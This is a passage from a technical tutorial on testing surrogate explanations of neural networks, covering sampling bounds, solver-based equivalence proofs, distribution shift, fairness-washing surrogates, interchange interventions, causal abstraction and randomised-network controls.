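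If the surrogate never disagrees with the network in the sample, a different calculation gives a tighter bound on the disagreement rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n inputs is (1 − r)^n. For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.001, so finding no disagreement in 3,000 inputs gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs with no disagreement.

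Three common practices weaken these guarantees:

- **Choosing the best of many surrogates on the test inputs.** The winner may simply have been lucky. To guarantee a margin of one point for all of 1,000 candidates at once, the Hoeffding calculation needs 52,984 inputs. The alternative is to test the winner again on a new sample.
- **Counting related inputs as independent.** Successive tokens in a document or states in a video game resemble each other, so 18,445 of them can carry much less information than 18,445 separate cases.
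- **Ignoring the size of each class.** If the network says yes to 5% of inputs, measuring agreement on those to within a point takes about 369,000 random inputs. Tredowicz and colleagues had only 64 test images that the network called beagles. Even a perfect score on 64 images leaves room for a disagreement rate of about 4.6%.

The figures of 18,445 and 3,000 apply only to the distribution the test inputs came from, so they give no guarantee for patients from another hospital.

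In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) searched a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 for small circuits that close quotation marks and brackets, and found some with near-perfect but not exact agreement. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 fresh ones. Later searches used more prompts and came closer, with 255 of 256 for brackets and 511 of 512 for quotation marks. The only bracket circuit that made no errors on a fresh test kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

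### Proof instead of sampling

Testing a sample of inputs cannot rule out rare disagreements on the rest. When there are few enough possible inputs, the surest method is to run both models on all of them (enumeration), which also gives the exact rate of disagreement. The four-input network has 16 input combinations, but a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million. *BehaVerify* (2026), a tool for checking control programs called behaviour trees, relies on enumeration when a tree uses a neural network. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within fixed ranges, so the tool can run every combination and replace the network with an exact table of its outputs.

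For larger or continuous sets of inputs, a constraint solver can search for a disagreement without trying each input. The user writes both models, including the input map g2, as logical and arithmetic conditions and asks the solver whether any permitted x satisfies f(x) ≠ g(x). The solver either returns such an x or proves there is none.

Suppose the inputs of the four-input network can be any numbers from 0 to 1. The surrogate "yes if either count is above 1.5" agrees with the network on all 16 binary inputs and on (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0). A solver can check each on/off pattern of the hidden units separately:

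1. With both units off, the network and the surrogate always say no.
2. With only h1 on, both say yes exactly when the first count is above 1.5. The same holds for h2 and the second count.
3. With both units on, the network says yes when the two counts add up to more than 2.5. Counts of 1.4 and 1.4 meet this condition, but neither is above 1.5.

The solver therefore returns a counterexample such as (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7), where the network outputs 0.3 and the surrogate outputs "no". Adding "or if the counts add up to more than 2.5" to the surrogate corrects it. A second search finds no disagreement, which proves that the two agree on every input in the range.

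Vidal and Ferry automate this loop to shrink a large set of decision trees without changing any of its outputs. A solver looks for an input on which the original and the smaller version differ, adds a constraint that forces them to agree there, and repeats until it finds no more. The born-again trees method does without the loop. It works through the regions into which a random forest's tests divide the inputs, and builds the smallest single tree that gives the same outputs everywhere. A surrogate with an input map can be exactly equivalent to the network only if g2 never maps two inputs to the same value when the network gives them different outputs.

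The difficulty of comparing two models depends on their types. Comparing two decision trees is quick, because a program can go through their leaves, but Vidal and Ferry report that deciding whether one tree matches a set of trees is NP-hard. For two ReLU networks, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether their outputs ever differ by at least ε is NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) extends this result to deciding whether they ever choose different labels. Researchers therefore don't expect any method to be fast in every case.

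Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. Marques-Silva (2022) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that modern solvers for true-or-false formulas routinely handle millions of variables. But neural networks also involve arithmetic, and attention multiplies one computed value by another, which makes the conditions much harder to solve.

Somani used a solver to prove that, in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets matched simple reference programs on all 128 inputs for each task. At the scale of GPT-2, the conditions for the original circuits were intractable, so Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs and retrained only the weights those heads use to read and write information. In the altered model, a circuit with three connections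 that needed only one of the two heads provably matched the rule for closing quotation marks on 1,280 listed prompts. Checking this and three other properties took 67 seconds.

Checking each of the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to compare the answers. The proof also shows that the circuit's answer stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01, which covers infinitely many cases. It applies to the altered model in exact arithmetic, so it does not establish that the original model works this way.

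Somani also tested short programs as explanations of small circuits without altering the circuits. Two programs, one for brackets and one for quotation marks, agreed with all the examples used to select them. The solver confirmed the bracket program but found a counterexample to the quotation mark program. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one. The proof for brackets compares the program with a small ReLU network that stands in for the circuit, so it also relies on a check that the ReLU network and the circuit match on every permitted input.

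One can also prove that the surrogate and the network approximately agree near a chosen input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) joins an image classifier and a candidate circuit into one network that outputs both sets of scores. A verifier then checks that the scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every small change to an image. The paper does this for networks that classify handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, among others. The guarantee covers a continuous range of inputs, but only around the images tested.

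*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, but for much larger models. It proves that two implementations of the same language model compute the same function, for models with up to 12 billion parameters, in under six minutes. The two implementations share their weights and most of their structure, so the prover has many intermediate steps to match. A surrogate simple enough to read shares few such steps with the network.

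## Testing the surrogate on inputs unlike those it was built from

A high fidelity score is evidence only about inputs like those tested. The surrogate "yes if either count equals 2" is exact on the 16 binary inputs but can fail on fractional inputs. For example, on (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0), the network outputs 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which means yes, but the surrogate outputs no.

The surrogate fails on many other inputs too. If each input is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the network outputs yes 28.9% of the time, but the surrogate almost never does, because the count is almost never exactly 2.

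| Surrogate | Agreement on the 16 binary inputs | Agreement on values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if either count equals 2 | 100% | 71.1% |
| Yes if either count is above 1.5 | 100% | 94.5% |
| Yes if either count is above 1.5 or they add up to more than 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build or test a model and the inputs it is later used on. A shift can happen without any new inputs if familiar ones become more or less common. For example, the surrogate that receives only the total of the four inputs is wrong on just two of the six inputs whose total is 2, and right on all others. If those six inputs are equally likely and together make up a share q of all inputs, the surrogate's agreement with the network is 1 − q/3. If every input contains exactly two ones, agreement is 67%, no better than always answering no.

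Anyone who knows the agreement at each total can predict that drop, but no measurement on binary inputs could have revealed the failure at (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). Burger therefore defines fidelity under a stated distribution of inputs, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate.

### Simplified transformers and new bracket structures

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether simplified copies of a transformer still match it on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often simplify a network's internal values to study them, for instance by plotting only a few dimensions. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified values back into the network and compared the resulting model with the original.

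Their main experiments used strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings and scored them on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. To predict the right type, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models seemed to do this in two steps. The attention head in the first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the head in the second layer uses the depth to find the matching bracket.

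An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for each available position, the key. Positions whose keys match the query best receive the most attention. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- They found the directions (singular vectors) that best summarise the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, and kept only the components along the top few.
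- They grouped the keys and the queries from those strings into clusters, and replaced each key or query with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. This is called one-hot attention, and it does not depend on any data.

One test set reused the structures of training strings (the order of opening and closing brackets) but changed the bracket types. Other test sets had new structures at familiar depths, or brackets nested more deeply than in training. The original models were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and right about 75% of the time on the deeper strings.

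With the keys and queries cut from 32 numbers to four, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on almost 100% of the familiar structures, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. Someone who studied only the simplified model would wrongly conclude that the original could not handle new structures. Clustering produced a similar gap between familiar and new structures.

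When the simplified heads erred on short strings with new structures, they usually attended to a bracket an even number of positions before the right one. This suggests that simplification preserved whether a depth is odd or even, which is prominent in the keys and queries, but lost some of the finer differences between depths. On the deeper strings, even an eight-dimensional version did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Its mistakes at shallower depths resembled the original's, so it could help explain why the original fails there.

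One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction and was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. It had matched the original on both familiar and new structures, so a match on new structures did not guarantee a match at greater depths. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to other brackets, and one-hot attention removed this fault. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore overestimate the original's accuracy on deeper strings.

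### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They tested them on other Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time and counted how often the simplified model matched the original's correct predictions. The match was consistently better on Java than on the unseen languages.

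The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and standard keywords, which a model can often predict from the nearby text. For repeated words, simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered the match to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unseen languages. This head appears to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Averaging over all the heads would largely hide its importance.

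Deeper nesting in Java functions produced no discernible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. Simplifying these models caused no gap when a verb appeared in new combinations, but it caused a small, consistent gap when the sequences were longer than in training.

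They offer two explanations for the gaps. The training strings contained no brackets deeper than ten, so singular vectors fitted to them may omit directions that the model uses only at greater depths. Fitting the simplification to deeper strings as well might help. Alternatively, a feature may account for very little of the variation in the keys and queries but still be essential for difficult inputs. Keeping only the directions with the most variation would then discard it, even if the data included those inputs. Neither explanation applies to one-hot attention, which involves no fitting.

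The models in these experiments were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps. Keeping more dimensions would preserve more of each head, so the results do not mean that every low-dimensional summary fails. Still, they show that nearly perfect agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones, even when the original model handles both well.

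### Tests on larger models

Later studies of models with billions of parameters mostly examine sparse autoencoders. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variance in one layer's activations the sparse features explained. Both autoencoders tested did worse on specialised text than on general text, but the size of the gap differed greatly between them.

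| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

Koriagin and colleagues trained their own Qwen autoencoder on educational web pages and used a published one for Llama. The Russian results show that the name of a shift is not enough to predict the size of the gap.

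*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The reconstructions preserved most of two models' ability to predict text, both on text like the autoencoders' training data and on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection. But Wikipedia articles differ only mildly from that training data, and loss recovery, which measures how much of the ability to predict text is preserved, can be high even for poor reconstructions.

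*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tested replacements for the MLP blocks of two models that reason at length before answering. The replacement for the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on data that matched the model's own training data, and it came close to the original's accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model's replacement was trained on data that did not match, and a gap in accuracy remained. Fine-tuning the MLP blocks directly left a similar gap, which suggests that the mismatched data caused most of it rather than the replacement's sparse features.

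A feature can also lose its apparent meaning when the inputs change, which matters if it is used as a named concept in an input map. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. The best features were about 80% accurate on the reading-comprehension questions used to select them. Several also worked well on equations with missing values but did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Simple linear classifiers trained on the activations reached about 90% on the original questions, but their performance also varied across the other datasets. Better features existed for some of those datasets, but selecting on one dataset did not find them.

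### Choosing test inputs and searching for disagreements

A builder should start by listing the ways inputs are likely to differ once the network is in use. For a medical network, they might come from a new hospital, older patients or a machine that reports values on a slightly different scale. For a language model, they might be in another language, be longer or contain spelling mistakes. Fidelity tests require only the network's answers, so a builder can test the surrogate on a new hospital's records before anyone knows what happened to the patients.

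Random samples from each setting estimate how often the surrogate fails there, but they can miss rare failures. A constraint solver can find some of these, as can the counterexample search used to extract automata. One can also build two or more surrogates that match the network equally well on familiar data, find inputs on which they disagree, and run the network on those. For example, the rules "either count equals 2" and "either count is above 1.5" disagree at (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0), and running the network once on that input rules out the first rule.

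*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer for every training string. The first checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also required proper nesting. All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfied the first rule but broke the second, as ")(" does.

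Some transformers followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group followed neither and judged the new strings by their first symbol. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. Someone fitting a surrogate only to their answers on familiar strings would have had no reason to include the shortcut.

Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a transformer would follow, although the effects of disabling those patterns on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on unfamiliar ones. These results come from artificial tasks with known rules. The plausible rules for a large language model are much harder to list, so a search among rival surrogates can miss the rule the network follows.

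Results from such a search should be reported separately from those of a random sample. If a search is designed to find only failures, the surrogate's failure rate on its inputs doesn't estimate how often the surrogate will fail in use.

### Reporting by region and refitting

A surrogate's fidelity can vary across regions of inputs, so it should be reported separately for each. *Faithful to What?* tested a linear surrogate of a network on Californian house prices, fitting it to the middle 80% of inputs by income. The surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 on both that middle 80% and the highest-income tenth, but only 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth. Part of this drop may arise because R² falls when the network's outputs vary less, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. Reporting the typical error alongside R² would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

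The highest-income homes also show why fidelity and accuracy need separate checks under a shift. The surrogate matched the network about as well as before, but it went from clearly less accurate than the network to slightly more accurate. The network had become much worse at predicting those prices.

When a test finds inputs on which the surrogate fails, the builder can add them to the data and refit. A correction like this gave the four-input surrogate its extra condition on the sum of the counts, which made it more faithful but longer. Sometimes it is better to keep a short surrogate and state that it applies only to binary inputs.

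Koriagin and colleagues refitted a sparse autoencoder without changing its existing features. They trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the errors that the original made on specialised text, then added the two outputs together. For Qwen, adding an autoencoder with 1,024 features, about five of them active at a time, raised the explained variance on Russian text from 0.455 to 0.725 and left it at 0.719 on general text. By contrast, retraining the whole autoencoder on United Nations debates raised its score on debates to 0.850 but lowered it on general text to 0.515. Any refit therefore needs a new test on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, excluding the failures used for refitting.

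No list of shifts will be complete, so it helps to have a warning sign during use. For the four-input surrogate, a count that is not a whole number is enough. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose a score for sparse autoencoders:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here x is the layer's activations, x̂ is their reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, z_i is the activation of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. The score is high when the reconstruction is poor or when usually inactive features activate strongly.

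In a small transformer trained on stories without spelling mistakes, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features in one layer. Typos in exam questions also activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B. A high count of active features shows that an input is unusual for the autoencoder, which is a good reason to check the explanation against the network. The count alone does not establish whether the explanation is right or wrong.

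### Surrogates that hide a protected attribute

When a classifier treats groups unfairly, someone can choose a surrogate that matches it closely on average but makes it look considerably fairer, as the work on LaundryML showed. The few disagreements between the two are then concentrated where the unfairness would be visible. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, similarly finds that models can agree in their predictions without agreeing on which inputs matter.

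Suppose x4 in the four-input network records a protected attribute, such as sex. Suppose also that the inputs are independent, with x3 equal to 1 in 10% of cases and each of the others equal to 1 in half of cases. The surrogate that checks only the first count agrees with the network in 96.25% of cases and never uses x4. But the network outputs yes in 32.5% of cases with x4 = 1 and 25% of cases with x4 = 0, while the surrogate outputs yes in 25% of cases in both groups.

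Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a simple relation that applies here. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, let the error on each case be the surrogate's answer minus the network's. In each group, the surrogate's rate of yes answers is the network's rate plus the average error. Subtracting one group from the other gives

surrogate's gap − network's gap = average error in group 1 − average error in group 0.

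In the example, the surrogate's gap is 0 and the network's is 7.5 percentage points, so the surrogate's gap minus the network's is −0.075. The average error is −0.075 for people with x4 = 1 and 0 for the others, so the difference in average error is also −0.075.

The direction of a surrogate's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a network approves 30% of one group and 10% of another, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95% of each. If all the errors in the first group are missed approvals and all those in the second are extra approvals, the surrogate approves 25% and 15%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 10, even though the surrogate agrees with the network equally often on both.

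Auditors can expose this problem if they can query the network and know which group each person belongs to. They can measure the network's own approval rates without using the surrogate, and compare agreement and average error by group on cases they choose themselves. They can also change only the protected attribute and run the network again, which reveals direct use of that attribute. In the example, switching x4 changes the network's answer for 7.5% of people but never changes the surrogate's. This check misses discrimination through correlated features, such as a postcode that largely reveals someone's race, so auditors still need to compare the approval rates.

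In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) developed a detector for deliberately misleading surrogates, based on differences in fidelity between subpopulations. They found that these differences were significantly larger for misleading surrogates than for honest ones, and that the detector still worked when an adversary knew about it and tried to avoid it.

A difference in fidelity between groups does not prove intent, though, because honest surrogates show such differences too. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and repeat offending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found such disparities more likely when the model being explained is complex and non-linear. Balagopalan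 and colleagues narrowed the gaps in some experiments by balancing the groups or giving more weight to poorly matched ones during fitting, but they did not eliminate them. They recommend telling users about any gaps that remain.

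## Testing whether the surrogate works the way the network does

Two models can give the same answer to every input and still reach it by different steps. On binary inputs, the rule "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" describes the four-input network exactly. So does

(x1 or x3) and (x1 or x4) and (x2 or x3) and (x2 or x4),

which is the same logical function written another way. Call them the pair rule and the clause rule. No fidelity score can separate them, and a solver would prove them equivalent. But only the pair rule has steps that match the network's. Its two brackets are true exactly when h1 and h2 are above 0, whereas each clause of the clause rule mixes an input from one half with an input from the other, which neither hidden unit does.

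With its first bracket deleted, the pair rule correctly predicts what the network does when an engineer holds h1 at 0, but deleting clauses from the clause rule never produces the same predictions. This difference matters to anyone who wants to repair or control the network.

### Swapping one internal value

An interchange intervention tests whether a step in the surrogate corresponds to a part of the network. It is also known as activation patching, and it works as follows:

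1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record an internal value.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but set that internal value to the recorded one.
3. Make the same swap in the surrogate, at the step that supposedly corresponds to the internal value.
4. Compare the two answers.

With 0000 as the base and 1100 as the source, h1 is 1 in the source run. Putting that value into the base run leaves h2 at 0 and gives an output of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network's answer is yes. In the pair rule, the matching swap makes "x1 and x2" true, so the answer is also yes. In the clause rule, if h1 corresponds to the clause "x1 or x3", the swap makes that clause true but leaves the other three false, so the answer is no.

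h1 does not correspond to all four clauses together, even though swapping all four gives yes in the previous example. With 0011 as the base and 0000 as the source, h1 is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing and the network still outputs yes because the second half is full. All four clauses are false on 0000, and one false clause is enough to make the clause rule output no, so swapping any one or more of them gives no. Therefore, no set of clauses can stand for h1.

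Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the surrogate and the network give the same answer. The four-input network has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source.

| Step matched to h1 | Base 0000, source 1100 | Base 0011, source 0000 | IIA over all 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x1 and x2" in the pair rule | yes (correct) | yes (correct) | 100% |
| "x1 or x3" in the clause rule | no (wrong) | no (wrong) | 68.8% |
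| all four clauses in the clause rule | yes (correct) | no (wrong) | 71.9% |

IIA, like plain agreement, needs to be compared with a baseline, and the comparison makes the two lower scores look worse. Swapping h1 changes the network's answer in only 72 of the 256 pairs, so a surrogate unaffected by the swap would also score 71.9%.

### Causal abstraction

A high IIA on some swaps is weaker than the claim that the network implements an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a stricter standard. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The algorithm H is an exact transformation of the network L if a map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, a map ω translates interventions, and

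τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Definition 3 has no counterpart to these maps, because g2 translates only inputs.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exactness still does not establish where in the network each variable of the algorithm is represented. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable a separate group of network variables and a map from the group's values to the variable's value. For the pair rule, "x1 and x2" gets the group {h1}, with 1 translated as true and 0 as false, and "x3 and x4" gets {h2}.

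A variable in the algorithm can correspond to a group of several units, and some parts of the network can be left out of the mapping. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with two four-unit hidden layers that checks whether two equalities, x1 = x2 and x3 = x4, are both true or both false. The algorithm's variable for x1 = x2 corresponds to two units in the first hidden layer, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and is true when those units have equal values. The second hidden layer does not correspond to anything in the algorithm.

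The standard also depends on which interventions count. Interchange interventions use only values that occur when the network runs on actual inputs. If the four-input network accepts fractions, h1 and h2 can both be 0.4, which gives an output of 0.3, meaning yes. A pair rule that treats 0.4 as false outputs no, so it is an abstraction of the network only on binary inputs.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

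Large networks seldom keep a variable in a convenient group of neurons, so researchers search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of a layer's activations. It runs the network on the base and source inputs, rotates both sets of activations, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match those the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap. The rotation is an alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a map to be linear.

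As the discussion of Definition 3 mentioned, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
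- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so it and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

Roughly speaking, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can distinguish the inputs and assign each one whatever activations lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The paper calls this a form of extreme overfitting.

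The theorem doesn't apply to the four-input network because the network violates the second assumption. Both hidden units are 0 on the inputs 0000 and 1000, but the clause "x1 or x3" is false on the first input and true on the second, so no map from the hidden units, however complicated, can recover that clause. A large language model loses far less information about its input, which makes it much easier to fit the wrong algorithm to it.

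The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. A small network learned to classify whether two equalities between lists of numbers were both true or both false. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that computes the equalities first was high in early layers and dropped considerably in the third, which seemed to show which layers held the results of the equalities. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network held those results.

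Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The candidate algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million or more parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached almost 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted this model nearly perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps fitted it nearly perfectly only when it was fully trained.

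The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps for the language models failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Besides limiting the map, researchers should therefore at least test the alignment on new names, sentence patterns and topics. How far to limit the map remains an open question, and the paper offers no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score.

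### The dispute over linear maps

Researchers disagree about how far linear maps can be trusted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping values along a single direction can create a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is

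0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

The signal passes through h3. The value h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The value h2 would affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

Now let the base be 1 and the source 5. Swapping h3 makes the output 5, as expected, but so does swapping along the diagonal between h1 and h2. The average of h1 and h2 is 0.5 in the base and 2.5 in the source, so the swap adds 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h1 has made h2 nonzero, and someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x in h1 and h2.

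Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP block in layer 8, which lies on the route, contributes little. But DAS found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the position. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

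| Activations swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
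| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the part that the relevant attention heads do not read makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as genuine and call the MLP direction an illusion. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones, which suggests the effect does not depend on what the block learned.

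Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that such directions will be common, but consider them ordinary features of the geometry of a network's activations. They make three main objections.

One objection is that the test would also reject h3. In the copying network, part of the h3 direction is disconnected too, since raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues remove that part and calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but they leave the remaining vector at its shortened length. Swapping along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The same calculation gives 5 for the diagonal between h1 and h2, so the test does not reject h3, but it cannot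 distinguish h3 from the diagonal either. Makelov and colleagues note that this distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

The objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and the fall in preference can exaggerate an effect. If the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, and that shifting the preference by almost half is therefore a large effect for one component.

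Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that a larger GPT-2 model recalls, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, so the algorithm it matched was just "give the source's answer". Nobody tested the directions on other facts.

The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone checking a surrogate. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they also found the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8 (IIA of about 70%) and almost none of it in the MLP block (4%). A surrogate that assigned this step to the MLP block would mislead an engineer, because swapping the whole block does not move the answer in the predicted direction. Comparing a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole component is therefore useful, whatever the effect is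 called.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure that does not need a dormant direction. They imagine giving an English language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but connects to nothing. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model then appears to choose the verb's number by gender, although adding the neuron did not change its behaviour on any sentence.

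Real models often have directions that separate inputs by a property the model doesn't use for the task. Sutter and colleagues trained linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found such false features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even when the maps are linear.

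### When several explanations pass

A surrogate can also pass a test that several different explanations would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A common test of a circuit sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which are interchangeable.

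Interventions show which circuit the network uses. When X = 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. An intervention also distinguished the pair rule from the clause rule, which no ordinary input could do.

The paper distinguishes two sources of the problem. If many models fit the same observations, the remedy is to restrict the class of admissible explanations. If the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, the remedy is to add interventions. Adding queries can never enlarge the set of explanations that answer all of them exactly. But in a large network, backup mechanisms may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal them. IIA scores one candidate at a time, so an incompatible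 algorithm could score just as high. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a single algorithm can have several valid alignments with the network. When several explanations survive, it is more honest to report them all.

### Controls with randomised networks

Repeating the procedure on a randomised copy of the network, the control suggested earlier for input maps, also helps to show whether a surrogate's score means anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this control into a statistical test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, runs the same method on each, and calculates

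p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

Suppose a surrogate's IIA is 92%, and three of 100 randomised copies reach 92% or more with the same kind of alignment map. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can be informative.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Each trial used 100 randomised copies.

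| Property and network | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
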